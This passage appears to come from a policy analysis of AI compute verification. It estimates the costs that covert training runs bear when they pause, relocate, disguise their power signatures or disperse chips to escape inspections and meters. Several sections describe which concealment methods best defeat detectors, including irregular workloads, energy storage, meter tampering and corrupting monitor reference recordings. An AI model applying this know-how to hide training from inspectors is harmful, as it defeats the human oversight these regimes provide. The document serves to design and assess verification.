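With G = F = 10 and c = 4, the chance of detection needed to deter falls from 10/20 = 0.5 to 6/20 = 0.3. This part of the effect counts as deterrence value. Measuring c on the same scale as G and F requires putting a value on the lost compute and the delay as well as the money.

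Precautions can make deterrence harder even though they cost the evader something, because they lower the chance of detection, and p in the formula is that chance with the precautions in place. Take G = F = 10 again, and suppose that inspectors would find an undisguised run with probability 0.6. That is above the threshold of 0.5, so inspections deter anyone who can't hide. Now suppose the evader can buy precautions that cost 4 and cut the probability to 0.2. The threshold falls to 0.3, but 0.2 is still below it. Cheating is worth 10 − 0.2 × 20 − 4 = 2, so the evader goes ahead. If the precautions were free, cheating would be worth 6, so their cost removes two-thirds of the expected gain. It would have to exceed 6 to deter the evader.

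A rational evader can't be worse off for having the option to hide, since it can always choose not to hide. The other parties gain when hiding gets more expensive or less effective, not because the evader hides.

Tougher enforcement can sometimes increase crime. Langlais's *Detection Avoidance and Deterrence* extends Malik's model and shows that more repressive policies can lead to fewer arrests and more crimes. *Crime and punishment* (Jensen, Kvaløy and colleagues, 2013) shows that a higher general level of punishment can increase crime if criminals can spend resources on avoiding detection, and applies the model to price-fixing cartels. Both results come from theoretical models and show only that this can happen, but something similar could happen with AI. A heavier penalty raises L, which makes better concealment worth buying, and an evader that has already paid for a well-hidden site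 may find that a larger run there costs little more to hide.

The value of the tax also depends on what the inspections are compared with. The evader in the example is worse off than it would be with no inspections, because it loses 4 to precautions and still faces a 20% chance of discovery. But the other parties are worse off than they would be with inspections the evader could not hide from, because they have only slowed the violation instead of deterring it. If the precautions use only a tenth of the evader's compute, that slowdown does not make up for the lost deterrence. Inspectors should therefore try to close off ways of hiding that use little compute, even though an evader who uses them still bears some tax.

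### Earlier versions of the argument

Parts of this argument are nearly seventy years old. Melman defines a workable inspection system by its ability to make evasion "extremely difficult". Producing 200 to 400 large missiles would take 40,000 to 80,000 man-years. Coordinating so many workers, materials and machines is hard enough in the open, and doing it secretly would need "extraordinary feats of organized ingenuity". Melman also set up three teams to devise ways around the inspections, and they too thought it would be very difficult to produce intricate weapons secretly. The study does not estimate how much this difficulty would add to the cost of evasion, since its figure of $2 million per intercontinental missile assumes ordinary quantity production without concealment. In the summary, Melman calls inspection systems workable in the sense that they can be "major deterrents", so the difficulty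 matters because it discourages people from trying.

The Congressional Research Service comes closer to making this distinction. It describes a verifiable treaty as a web of provisions meant to deter cheating, "to make cheating more complicated and more expensive", or to make detection more timely, which suggests that the expense might be a benefit in its own right. It adds that a country might have to build or alter facilities to hide a violation, which would raise the cost and could reduce the country's confidence in the weapons concerned. But it treats this as a form of deterrence, because the added cost might discourage the violation. It doesn't discuss a country that bears the cost and cheats anyway.

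Recent work on AI mostly defines verification in terms of detection and leaves out the cost of evasion. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogs 28 mechanisms, and those aimed at secret projects are meant to "detect, identify, or prevent" them. Koopmanschap and Barten sort the policies in their eight proposals by whether they keep new chips under control, find hidden capacity or stop monitored sites from breaking the rules. None of these three groups covers imposing costs on an evader who stays hidden.

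Nobody seems to have set out the full argument, from the evader's fear to the other parties' benefit. Kimpson and colleagues come closest. They conclude from simulations and small-scale training that a modest power meter can make hidden training "both detectable and expensive". They treat the expense as a merit of metering alongside detection, and they measure it, which Melman and the Congressional Research Service did not. But their evader is hiding from a permanent meter, so their figures apply to precautions kept up throughout the run, not to those taken for a visit. They also consider only the burden on the evader, not what the other parties gain from it.

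## What it costs to pause or move a run for a visit

An evader that expects inspectors can stop its covert run, prepare the site, and resume training after they leave. If it has n stand-downs a year and each lasts D days, then

share of the year lost = n × D / 365

When nothing else slows the run, this share is the evasion tax. Parshall considers an evader that trains only half the time. This effectively halves its chips, so it must either accept half the computing or find twice as many chips and sites. Pauses for visits would rarely lose that much computing, but the loss grows quickly if each pause lasts for days.

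### Where the days go

D has five parts: stopping the job, clearing the site, waiting for the inspectors, the visit itself, and restarting. Clearing the site means doing whatever the evader has to do before it can safely let inspectors in.

Measurements have been published only for stopping and restarting, because engineers have to do both in every large run. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 504-chip Korean cluster, cites Meta's training of Llama 3.1-405B on up to 16,384 chips, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or nearly eight a day. A few visits a year add very little to the interruptions a run of that size already has.

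An evader can save its progress and stop a run within seconds. Lablup estimates that saving a checkpoint took 18 to 32 seconds on the Korean cluster. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that each save paused the training of a 256-billion-parameter model for 13 seconds with a common method and 0.02 seconds with the company's own. If the evader has no time to save, it loses the work done since the last checkpoint. For a run on about 16,000 chips that saves every half hour, *Checkmate* (2025) puts the average loss at 4,096 chip-hours, or 15 minutes of work per chip.

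Restarting a run takes minutes. *BootSeer* (Li, Zhi and colleagues, 2025) reports startup times for two large jobs at ByteDance. A job on 11,520 chips took about 4.6 minutes to start, including more than three minutes to reload the checkpoint. A job on 384 machines took 16 minutes because it had more to load. On Lablup's cluster, loading took 33 minutes on average. Rebuilding the network connections between chips can also be slow. *FFTrainer* (2025) cites 1,000 seconds for 2,048 chips, but the 11,520-chip job needed only 6.7 seconds, so the time seems to depend heavily on the software.

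Software can automate restarts and make them faster still, but this would save an evader little time. In a test with a small model, the system in *PHOENIX* (2026) resumed training in about 30 seconds, while an ordinary restart took 150 seconds, and the run then had to repeat lost work. Even at Lablup's speeds, saving and reloading take about 34 minutes, or 0.6% of a four-day stand-down. Eliminating that time would save an evader with six visits a year about three and a half hours a year.

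Restarts sometimes fail. On Lablup's cluster, only 13 of 104 manually started sessions reached training. Median downtime was 3.3 hours when staff handled the recovery and 1.9 hours in the four cases where automatic retries worked. The slowest manual recovery took 53 hours, and Lablup attributes such delays to failures at night or on weekends. In another case, retries failed for hours because nobody had renewed the licenses after replacing hardware. These were recoveries from breakdowns, so a planned stop on healthy machines should go better. But a covert project has fewer people it can call at night, and a single 53-hour recovery would add more than two days to D.

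That leaves clearing, waiting and the visit. No one has published figures for these, so the example below assumes them.

### Six visits to 10,000 chips

Suppose an evader paid $400 million for 10,000 chips, or $40,000 each. That is between the $31,000 or so per chip that Scher and colleagues' price for 16 H100s works out to and the roughly $50,000 implied by the estimates in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, which include servers and networking. If the evader writes them off evenly over four years, the chips lose $100 million in value a year, or about $274,000 a day.

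Suppose clearing takes a day, waiting a day and a half, and the visit a day. Restoring the site and restarting takes another half day, so D is four days. With six visits a year, the evader loses

6 × 4 / 365 = 24 / 365 ≈ 6.6%

Under the assumptions Scher and colleagues use for run times, 10,000 H100s could do about 2 × 10^25 FLOP of training in 24 days, roughly twice the figure Wasil and colleagues give for the most powerful systems of 2024. But the evader still has the other 341 days of the year, in which the same chips can do about 14 times as much.

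False warnings can cost more than the visits. If the evader also stands down for two false warnings per real visit, it has 18 stand-downs a year:

18 × 4 / 365 = 72 / 365 ≈ 19.7%

This assumes that a false warning stops training for as long as a real one. If the evader resumes after two days when no inspectors come, it loses 48 days, or 13.2% of the year. The formula also overstates the loss when stand-downs overlap. If warnings arrive at random and each keeps the site idle for the next four days, the share lost is 1 − e^(−nD/365), or about 17.9% instead of 19.7%.

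An evader could sensibly stop training even for a rumor that is probably false. A four-day stand-down costs it about $1.1 million in idle chips. Suppose that discovery would cost it $10 billion, that inspectors would certainly find an active run, and that standing down would prevent discovery. Stopping is then worthwhile if the chance that the warning is true is above about 1 in 9,000. If the evader is in a race and values a day of training at $10 million, the threshold rises only to 1 in 250. On these numbers, two false warnings per visit is a cautious guess, although an evader that stopped for every rumor would never finish its run. The number of rumors that would reach it is unknown.

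The length of the stand-down matters as much as the number:

| Length of each stand-down | 6 a year | 18 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.07% | 0.2% |
| 1 day | 1.6% | 4.9% |
| 2 days | 3.3% | 9.9% |
| 4 days | 6.6% | 19.7% |
| 7 days | 11.5% | 34.5% |
| 14 days | 23.0% | 69.0% |

An evader that only has to stop the job is near the top of the table, where visits barely slow training. This is the main weakness of the argument at declared sites, where the chips are legal. Visits slow training substantially only if clearing the job takes a long time, the visit is long, or the evader has to wait a long time for inspectors to arrive.

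The waiting time depends on how precise the warning is. An evader that knows inspectors will arrive on Thursday morning can train until it has just enough time to clear the site. One that hears of a visit "sometime this month" might stop for weeks. Inspectors can also lengthen D by staying longer. Extending each visit from one day to four raises D from four days to seven and the total loss over six visits to 11.5%, though compliant operators would have to put up with the longer visits too.

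### Lost time and idle capital are one loss

The evader loses 24 days of training to six visits. During that time, its $400 million worth of chips sit idle and lose $6.6 million in value. The $6.6 million is what the evader paid for the computing it didn't get, so adding it to the 24 days would count the same loss twice.

The evasion tax is better measured in days than in dollars, because the dollar figure depends on how many years the hardware is written off over. Fortune (2026) reports that companies such as Microsoft and Amazon write off AI hardware over roughly five or six years, while its economic life seems to be about three. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, puts the useful life at one to three years. According to National Law Review, Nvidia defends periods of four to six years. An idle day costs $548,000 with a two-year write-off and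 $183,000 with a six-year one, but the run loses 24 days in either case.

A pause saves some electricity, but the savings are small compared with the cost of leaving the data center idle. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data center at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. Spread over four years, the up-front cost is $9.5 billion a year, more than ten times the running cost, only part of which a pause saves.

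A more serious objection is that an evader at a declared site could use the chips for permitted, paid work until the inspectors leave, rather than let them sit idle. Fortune puts the annual profit from an H100 in its second year at $36,000, or about $99 a day. For 10,000 chips, that is almost $1 million a day, over three times what they lose in value, so the evader might make money overall during a stand-down.

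But the evader could have earned that money on any other day and chose to train instead, so a day of training must be worth more to it than $1 million. Paid work could bring in up to $24 million over six stand-downs, which offsets much of the financial loss but doesn't recover any of the 24 lost days. The money speeds up the run only if the evader can buy more chips with it and find somewhere to put them. Fortune's figure is probably too high for four-day contracts, and an undeclared site can't openly take customers at all.

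### The engineers' time

Staff time adds to the cost of idle chips. Suppose ten engineers each spend 125 working days preparing for visits, twenty people work on each four-day stand-down, and each person costs $2,000 a day. Preparation then costs $2.5 million and each stand-down costs $160,000. With six stand-downs, staff costs in the first year are about $3.5 million, on top of the $6.6 million in idle capital.

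Most of that is a one-time cost, because the evader can reuse software and procedures. On the same assumptions, the second year costs less than $1 million. Much of the software would exist even without inspections. ByteDance, for example, built its recovery system because chips fail, and the parts of it with published sizes add up to about 40,000 lines of code.

Preparing for visits could slow the training by taking people away from improving the run. ByteDance's engineers kept tuning their code during two long runs, and by the end the chips reached 1.25 times their initial efficiency in one run and 1.58 times in the other. If preparing for inspectors delayed a 1.25-fold improvement by 30 days, the run would lose the equivalent of six days at the faster speed, a quarter of the time lost to the six stand-downs.

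An evader could avoid this delay by hiring more engineers, and would then pay their wages instead. Including both the wages and the delay for the same work would again be double counting. Hiring may be harder for a covert project, since each new engineer is another person who knows about the run.

### Moving the run instead

An evader with a second site can move the run there during a visit, usually by transferring only the checkpoint. On Lablup's cluster, a checkpoint for a model with 102 billion parameters was about 1.3 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection can transfer in about 17 minutes. The second site also needs the training data, enough chips, and staff who can run the job.

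Spare chips are by far the largest expense. To keep training at full speed during visits, the evader needs another 10,000 chips, which cost $400 million and lose $100 million in value a year. If they are idle between visits, their only benefit is to avoid stand-downs that cost $6.6 million. An evader that owns 20,000 chips and trains on only half of them faces an evasion tax of at least 50%. It would do much better to train on all 20,000 and pause for visits. A smaller reserve has the same problem, because each spare chip is idle for 341 days a year so that it can work for 24.

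Relocation therefore makes sense only when the spare chips have other work. A government with several large data centers could borrow 10,000 chips for a few days and postpone their usual jobs. The run would then stop only while it moved. If each move takes half a day, and each visit requires a move out and a move back, six visits would stop training for six days, or 1.6% of the year. The government would also lose the value of the postponed work, up to about $1 million a day at Fortune's rate, or less if the original site can take over some of it.

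Moving the run to a second site may be the cheapest option for a state with many sites, so visits may not always delay an evader by weeks. But inspectors might then find the run at either site, and two sets of staff have to keep the secret. If the evader employs twenty extra people at the second site only for this, at $2,000 each per day for 250 working days, they cost $10 million a year. That is more than the cost of the capital left idle by six pauses.

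Moving the chips themselves is much slower. Under Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, a country must give 14 days' notice of any transfer of AI chips, wait for approval and let inspectors observe it. The draft also prohibits rotating small, unmonitored groups of chips among sites to defeat monitoring. An evader with undeclared chips would ignore these rules, but it would still have to dismantle the cluster, transport it and rebuild it somewhere with enough power and cooling. If this took 14 days each time, six moves would take 23% of the year, and the evader would have to pay for a second building.

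### What the evader can do without notice

Pausing and moving both require usable notice, so the cost of a visit depends on how inspectors schedule it.

With scheduled visits, the evader doesn't have to wait and can train until it needs to start clearing the site. In the example, D falls from 4 days to 2.5, so six visits take 15 days of training, or 4.1% of the year. The evader can reduce this loss further by doing maintenance during the stand-down. Training sessions occupied about 96.6% of the time on Lablup's cluster, which leaves roughly 12 days of downtime a year, and an evader could move some of it to coincide with visits.

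The evader also loses 4.1% to random visits announced a week ahead. It can ignore rumors because the official notice always comes in time, but it can no longer plan maintenance months in advance.

The evader loses more when official notice is too short to pause or move the run and it has to rely on leaks, because some leaks will be false and it will interrupt the run for visits that never happen. The 19.7% figure applies to this case.

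| Kind of visit | Evader's response | Share of the year lost to pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled | pauses for the known date | 4.1% |
| Random, with a week's notice | pauses after the announcement | 4.1% |
| Short-notice, with leaks | pauses for every warning, true or false | 19.7% |
| Short-notice, without leaks | cannot pause in time | 0% |

The last row shows no loss from pauses because pausing is no longer possible, so inspectors see the site as it is on an ordinary day. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which deals with outside reviews of AI companies, gives this as the advantage of unannounced evaluations, since reviewers can be more confident that they are seeing normal operations rather than something prepared for them. It also warns that such reviews are burdensome to organize, and that an honest developer might have to free up staff at short notice or pause a large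 training run.

In the example, the evader needs about a day to stop the run and clear the site, so the 24 hours that Scher and colleagues allow before a challenge inspection would be just enough. The evader could shorten the time needed by keeping the site almost ready for inspection all year, but that would be a form of standing concealment, which would burden the run every day.

Better records would also make pausing less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers surprise inspections deployable now but notes that they take a lot of labor and can't provide continuous monitoring. An evader that pauses for visits relies on the gaps between them. Scher and Thiergart describe a way to close those gaps with compute accounting, in which a data center keeps a register of what its chips have done and lets verifiers check it. The operator has to show that the unaccounted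 chip-hours are too few to allow a violation. In the example, a pause clears the site for 24 days, but the evader would still have to explain 82 million chip-hours from the other 341 days. Scher and Thiergart expect this verification to be difficult, partly because rerunning samples of the declared work requires a data center that both sides trust.

An evader that gets no usable notice of a visit has three options. It can conceal the run at all times, which slows training or makes learning less efficient, as Kimpson and colleagues found for an operator hiding from a power meter. It can abandon the run, which counts as deterrence. Or it can train without precautions and accept the risk of being caught. This adds no overhead, and a short run may finish before any visit. If visits come at random and average six a year, a 60-day run has a 37% chance of finishing before the first one, while a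 year-long run has about a 1 in 400 chance.

Removing usable notice doesn't necessarily raise the evasion tax. If standing concealment takes up 2% of the compute, an evader that used to lose 4.1% to pauses loses less after switching to it. But the evader could have used standing concealment before and chose to pause instead, presumably because concealment is more likely to be discovered while inspectors are in the building. Losing the option to pause therefore can't leave the evader better off overall, though it may lose less training time and face a greater chance of being caught.

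## What it costs to keep a run hidden all the time

Standing concealment is concealment that an evader keeps up every day. Researchers know more about how much training is lost to it than to pausing, because they have tried several kinds on real chips and measured the loss. The losses are often around half of the compute, far above the 4% to 20% in the examples of stand-downs. But most of these precautions protect against power meters and size limits, so random visits can account for only some of the loss.

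Some of the figures below are for disguising work at a declared site, and others are for spreading undeclared chips over many small buildings. They apply to different evaders, so they shouldn't be added together.

Some studies report the cost as extra compute and others as lost speed. If hiding a run takes a fraction x more compute to reach the same result, then

evasion tax = x / (1 + x)

so 100% more compute is a tax of 50%. A loss of training speed is already a tax and needs no conversion.

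### Hiding from a power meter

During a large training run, the chips switch about once a second between heavy calculation and exchanging results, so the building's power draw rises and falls in a regular cycle. Inference normally has no regular cycle. Kimpson and colleagues built a detector that follows the training cycle, even when it drifts, using readings from a single meter for the whole facility. They assume that the operator knows exactly how the detector works but can't tamper with the meter.

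One study had no readings from a real facility, so it simulated the power draw of a data center that had declared inference as its main job. It then tested eight ways to hide training across 46 settings. In 43 of these, a detector still found training in at least 95% of five-minute recordings.

Making the timing irregular slowed training considerably and worked badly. At one setting, training took 159% longer, a 61% drop in speed, and 24% of the recordings were hidden. At a stronger setting, training took 375% longer, a 79% drop in speed, and only 12% were hidden.

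Making the workload irregular worked much better, and one version hid 73% of the recordings. The chips still run at full speed, but the model learns less from each operation. To measure this loss, Kimpson and colleagues trained a language model with 30 million parameters on 400 million tokens (short pieces of text), using one Nvidia A100 chip. With the version that hid best, the model ended up only as good as an ordinary run gets after about 207 million tokens, so hiding took 93% more compute. With another version, the equivalent was about 109 million tokens, or 267% more compute. The tax, meaning the share of compute lost to hiding, was 48% for the first version and 73% for the second.

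The version with the 73% tax was also easier to detect than the one with the 48% tax. Because a real run lasts for months, Kimpson and colleagues simulated whole days of metering and let the evidence from each five-minute recording accumulate. The detector flagged all 200 runs that used the higher-tax version within six hours. Of the 200 that used the lower-tax version, it flagged 44% within an hour and 87% within a day, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. An evader has no reason to choose the higher-tax version, so 48% is the better guide. Even that is slightly high, because adjusting the training procedure to suit the hiding lowered the extra compute to 81%, a tax of 45%.

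The tax applies only to the 13% of runs that got through the day without raising an alarm. For 25 of the 200 runs, the test would not have raised an alarm however long it went on. Whether a run escaped depended partly on things its operator can choose, so an evader that knows the detector well might be able to escape deliberately.

### Hiding from a sensor on the chip

A sensor closer to the chip picks up much more detail. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 1,610 five-second recordings, covering 17 AI models with 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 kinds of other work. When no attempt was made to hide the work, their classifier told training, inference and other work apart with 97% accuracy.

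They then tried four kinds of hiding: slowing the chip, mixing in decoy work, rearranging part of the training step, and training only a small part of the model between decoys. These reduced training speed by 28.1% to 69.3%. For three of the four, a classifier that had never seen the method still caught at least 99% of the recordings. Training a small part of the model worked best. The classifier caught 48% to 88% of those recordings, but an extra rule raised that to at least 98%. That method also limits what the model can learn, which the speed figures don't include, and it would probably be little use for training a new model from scratch.

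| Kind of hiding | Reported cost | Evasion tax | Stretch factor | What escaped detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular timing (Kimpson and colleagues) | 159% more time | 61% | 2.6 | 24% of five-minute recordings |
| Irregular workload, cheaper version (same) | 93% more compute | 48% | 1.9 | 13% of runs after a day |
| Irregular workload, costlier version (same) | 267% more compute | 73% | 3.7 | no runs after six hours |
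| Four methods on one chip (Gargiulo and Kulp) | 28–69% of speed | 28–69% | 1.4–3.3 | at most 2% of recordings, with the extra rule |

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested a classifier meant to detect hidden training from readings that chips report about themselves, such as power, temperature and memory use. They improved the disguises and the classifier in turn over five rounds, on nine models of Nvidia chip. The classifier reached 98.2% accuracy overall, but only 43% to 87% on the hardest disguises. They argue that evaders would lose throughput, much as covert cryptocurrency miners lose profit when they hold back to avoid notice. They also point out that after each forward pass through the model, training needs a backward pass with about twice as many operations, and no disguise removes the energy those operations use.

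### Why the true price may be lower

All these experiments were small. The language model that Kimpson and colleagues trained has less than a ten-thousandth as many parameters as Llama 3.1-405B. They measured a 267% increase in compute for the more compute-intensive version, while a formula from earlier research predicted 163%. For other levels of noise in the training signal, the same formula gives increases of 53% to 184%, or a tax of 35% to 65%. The power readings were synthetic, and they have not compared their model of inference with measurements from real servers.

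A more basic problem is that researchers can only test the hiding methods they think of, while an evader will use whichever method works with the least slowdown. A new method can only reduce the slowdown needed to stay hidden, while better detectors can increase it. Against two simpler detectors in the same study, an irregular workload hid 88% of the recordings without slowing the chips, so the slowdown depends as much on the inspectorate's equipment as on the evader's skill.

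Energy storage is probably the most important untested method. Batteries or similar equipment between the chips and the meter could even out the power draw without slowing the training. The evader would have to pay for the equipment, its upkeep and some wasted electricity, but these expenses would reduce the amount of training only if money limits it. Kimpson and colleagues suggest moving the meter to the chips' side of the storage or adding one to the storage itself. They also note that data centers may install such equipment to help the power grid, so its presence does not prove evasion.

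Software can also smooth the power draw, and Parshall cites a tool that does this and reduces throughput by less than 5%. If that were enough to hide a run, the figures in the table would be far too high. But in simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the detector caught every run that used a similar kind of smoothing, at every strength they tried. Nobody has tested this at a real facility.

Hiding should also be easier at a site where some training is legal. The detector would find the rhythm of a permitted run too, so inspectors would also need to know how large the run is. The same three researchers study that problem in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), which derives an upper limit on how much hidden computing is possible at a given power reading. They describe this limit as weak against an operator who is trying to hide something.

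### Spreading the chips over many small sites

The chips used to train a model are normally in one building because they have to exchange results constantly. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model and combine the copies only occasionally, which works over an ordinary internet connection. An evader could use these methods to train a large model across several clusters, each too small to need registration.

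Estimates of how many sites a hidden run would need differ widely. For a run of 10^26 FLOP completed within two years on sites with 16 H100s each, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* estimates 4,706 sites. Parshall revises the same simulator and gets between 124 and 298.

Parshall's lowest figure, 124 sites, is the number needed if chips worked as well apart as they do together. The evasion tax is the share of sites needed only because they don't, which for 298 sites is 1 − 124/298 = 58%.

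| Size of run | Sites with no penalty | Sites if memory is unlimited | Sites under the memory cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | 13 (no tax) | 15 (13% tax) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 124 | 131 (5% tax) | 298 (58% tax) |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,235 | 1,313 (6% tax) | 33,838 (96% tax) |

Memory matters because every site has to hold a full copy of the model. The draft treaty that Parshall works from limits an unregistered site to 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. An evader that stays within the limit has to train a smaller model for much longer to reach the same quality. One that exceeds it loses only about 5%, but Parshall thinks only a state might make the effort this would take.

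Rahman, who recommended such a limit, estimates that it would raise the cost of a 10^25 FLOP model by about half, which is a tax of a third. That is more than Parshall's 13% for a run of the same size, but both find that the limit makes a real difference.

On the same measure, Rahman's 4,706 sites imply a tax of 97%. Most of the gap between that and Parshall's figures seems to come from internet speed, which Rahman assumes is 100 megabits per second and Parshall assumes is ten times that. If the chips ran at 40% of their top speed, as Parshall assumes, 4,706 sites could do about 3.8 × 10^27 operations in two years. Rahman's figures imply about 2.5 × 10^26, a fifteenth of that, apparently because the chips spend most of their time waiting for data. Training on scattered copies is also less efficient, which accounts for the remaining factor of 2.5.

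Rahman's results for a smaller run support this explanation. For 10^25 FLOP, the number of sites falls from 34 to 16 when the connection improves from 100 megabits to a gigabit per second, and 16 is close to the 13 to 15 in Parshall's table. Parshall's assumption also seems more realistic, since Rahman concedes that a fast connection costs very little compared with the hardware at each site and that regulators couldn't realistically prevent it.

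Parshall also fixed how the simulator searches for the best setup and changed the penalty for combining copies that have drifted apart. That penalty is the largest loss in most of Rahman's runs and can leave as little as 15% of the compute. Parshall applies it only to the part of a language model's error that more training could remove, which makes dispersal appear to lose less compute.

Neither estimate is reliable at 10^26 FLOP. Rahman fitted the simulator to experiments with at most 16 copies of the model and extrapolated to up to 250 times that number. The largest published run of this kind used about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 200 times less. Google and others are still improving these methods, so the overhead of dispersal will probably fall.

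### Electricity bills and repairs

Scattered sites have other drawbacks that the simulator leaves out. Most businesses use much less power at night, whereas a training run draws power around the clock. Parshall finds that only 0.8% of the larger buildings in one set of measurements had a load that steady. An evader could imitate an office by training only half the time, which would waste half of the chips' capacity. It could avoid that loss by finding a much larger business willing to host the chips behind its meter.

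The machines also need repairs. Parshall estimates about one hands-on repair per 16-chip site per year, which for 130 sites keeps at least one or two technicians busy full time. At the $2,000 a day assumed earlier, two technicians working 250 days a year cost $1 million. Their wages add little to the cost of the chips, which is about $65 million for 131 sites at $500,000 per 16 chips.

The larger problem for the evader is that electricians, internet providers and the host's own staff might notice an unusual installation. If the evader delays repairing a broken site to save on staff, its electricity use stops and resumes days later, which can draw attention. Putting the sites close together lets one technician cover them all, but it adds the electricity use of thousands of households to one part of the grid.

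### Which of these costs random visits can claim

An evader that inspectors could visit at an hour's notice has to keep its logs, screens and staff ready for them every day. It could clearly drop some of these precautions if inspections ended, even if every other rule stayed in force. Nobody has measured how much of a burden they are, but they probably use very little compute.

The large taxes at declared sites come from meters, which keep recording between visits. If the meters would work just as well without visits, none of the 48% can be attributed to random visits.

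It might not work as well, though. Kimpson and colleagues assume a tamper-evident meter, on which interference leaves traces, but somebody has to inspect the meter to find them. Suppose an evader can tamper with a meter that nobody checks and lose only 2% of its compute. The 7% below is the loss from six four-day pauses, the 2% is invented, and the 48% excludes any loss from pauses.

| | No visits | Random visits |
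|---|---|---|
| No meter | 0% | 7% |
| Meter | 2% | 48% |

Here visits add 7 percentage points at a site without a meter and 46 at a site with one. Meters add 2 points without visits and 41 with them. Adding the 46 points for visits to the 41 for meters gives 87, more than the whole 48% tax, because most of the tax arises only when a site has both. If nobody could tamper with the meter, the tax from a meter alone would rise from 2% to 48%, and visits would add nothing. The contribution of visits could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 46 points, depending on how long a meter stays reliable when nobody checks it, which no study has measured.

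Some evidence suggests that meters need people on site. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a monitor that learns what the permitted work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else. On one H200, it caught all 188 scored episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. But it needs a reference recording of the permitted work, and making one requires access to the operator's own chips.

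If inspectors accidentally leave a permitted job out of that recording, the monitor usually raises constant alarms and they notice the mistake. But an operator who corrupts the recording can keep the monitor from raising any alarm about hidden training. Inspectors can test for this by running known training and checking that the monitor raises an alarm, although Kimpson finds a kind of corruption that passes the test. Inspectors would need to supervise the recording, and probably return whenever the permitted work changes.

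They could do that by appointment, however. Random timing helps mainly against an evader who would tamper with the equipment and restore it before a scheduled check. Gargiulo and Kulp expect their probe to need continuous monitoring on site, which is closer to resident inspectors than to random visits. Readings that the chips report about themselves need even more protection, since the operator controls the software that passes them on. Rahman and Tajdari assume special hardware that prevents the operator from tampering with the readings.

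Visits also matter after an alarm. Kimpson and colleagues tried five loads that resemble training but are not covert runs, including a faulty power controller and a periodic stream of customer requests. Their classifiers labeled each one as training at least 97% of the time. An alarm alone therefore proves little, and an evader might not bother to hide from a meter if inspectors couldn't enter the building after an alarm. But an alarm would prompt these visits, so they don't add to the case for random ones.

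Random visits are more clearly responsible for the compute an evader loses by splitting its chips across sites. Satellites can't reliably spot a site with 2,048 H100s, and Parshall finds that one such site could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in two years with no loss from splitting. But few businesses in the United States are large enough to hide a site of that size. Inspectors who know what size to look for therefore need only 329 random visits a year for a 95% chance of finding it, compared with 2,649 for the 131 small sites. An inspectorate that makes 1,000 random visits a year thus gives the evader a good reason to split up its chips, which loses it about 5% of its compute, or 58% if it stays within the memory cap.

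The difference between 5% and 58% comes from the cap, which visits only help to enforce. An evader that ignored the cap and the registration limit could use 128-chip sites. Even with the same memory per chip, it would need 19 sites instead of the 16 required without penalties, a tax of 16%. Registration and chip tracking discourage this by making larger purchases conspicuous. Inspectors who find a 16-chip site may also struggle to act on it. A single cluster of that size is legal under the draft, and Rahman warns that they might not be able to prove it belongs to a larger run.

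## What a slower run means: later completion and longer exposure

An evader that loses part of its compute to precautions finishes late, or finishes on time with less training done. The stretch factor, 1 / (1 − tax), is how many times longer the run takes. With a tax of 50% the factor is 2, so a 12-month covert run takes 24 months. If the evader has to stop after 12 months, perhaps because a rival is about to reach the same capability openly, it will have used only half the compute it planned.

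| Evasion tax | Stretch factor | Time for a 12-month run |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 1.08 | 13 months |
| 20% | 1.25 | 15 months |
| 50% | 2 | 24 months |
| 60% | 2.5 | 30 months |
| 75% | 4 | 48 months |

The delay grows faster than the tax. Raising the tax from zero to 10% adds just over a month to a 12-month run, while raising it from 50% to 60% adds six months. Pauses for visits therefore delay an evader more if it is also disguising the run. Pauses that take up 20% of the time add three months to an undisguised 12-month run, but six months to one that a disguise has already stretched to 24 months.

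### Breakout time

Breakout time is the interval between deciding to cheat and having the forbidden capability. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where it usually means the time a country needs to make enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. Inspectors have to find the violation, and other governments have to respond, before this interval ends.

The large training run is only part of the breakout time for an AI project. The evader also has to collect chips and find somewhere to put them. It has to run many smaller experiments to choose its data, test its methods and find out why something failed. Copying published methods would spare it some of these experiments, but probably not all.

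Suppose collecting the chips takes six months, the experiments another six and the large run 12, which makes 24 months in total. A 50% tax doubles the large run but doesn't slow down the buying of chips. Its effect on the experiments is somewhere in between, because research needs people as well as computers. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a forecasting model from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, represents this with a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics:

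rate of progress = labor^a × compute^(1 − a)

If labor and compute count equally (a = 0.5), halving the compute cuts the rate of progress to about 71%. The experiments then take 8.5 months instead of six, and the breakout time is 6 + 8.5 + 24 = 38.5 months. That is 1.6 times as long as before, less than the stretch factor of 2, which would apply in full only if compute limited every stage of the project.

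### How progress shortens the delay

Training methods improve, so an evader can reach the same model quality with less compute if it waits. If software efficiency grows threefold a year, it makes up for a 50% tax once it has doubled:

ln 2 / ln 3 = 0.63 years, or about 7.6 months

At 1.5-fold a year this takes about 20 months.

A related calculation shows how long a run is worth making at all. Parshall takes it from a 2022 article by Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI. It assumes that a developer commits to its hardware, methods and budget when a run starts. Suppose the run has to end on a given date. Starting earlier gives it more time, but also older chips, worse methods and less money. If these improve at a combined rate g, a run of length T achieves useful compute in proportion to

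T × e^(−gT)

This is largest when T = 1/g, so

longest worthwhile run = 1 / (growth in hardware + growth in software + growth in spending)

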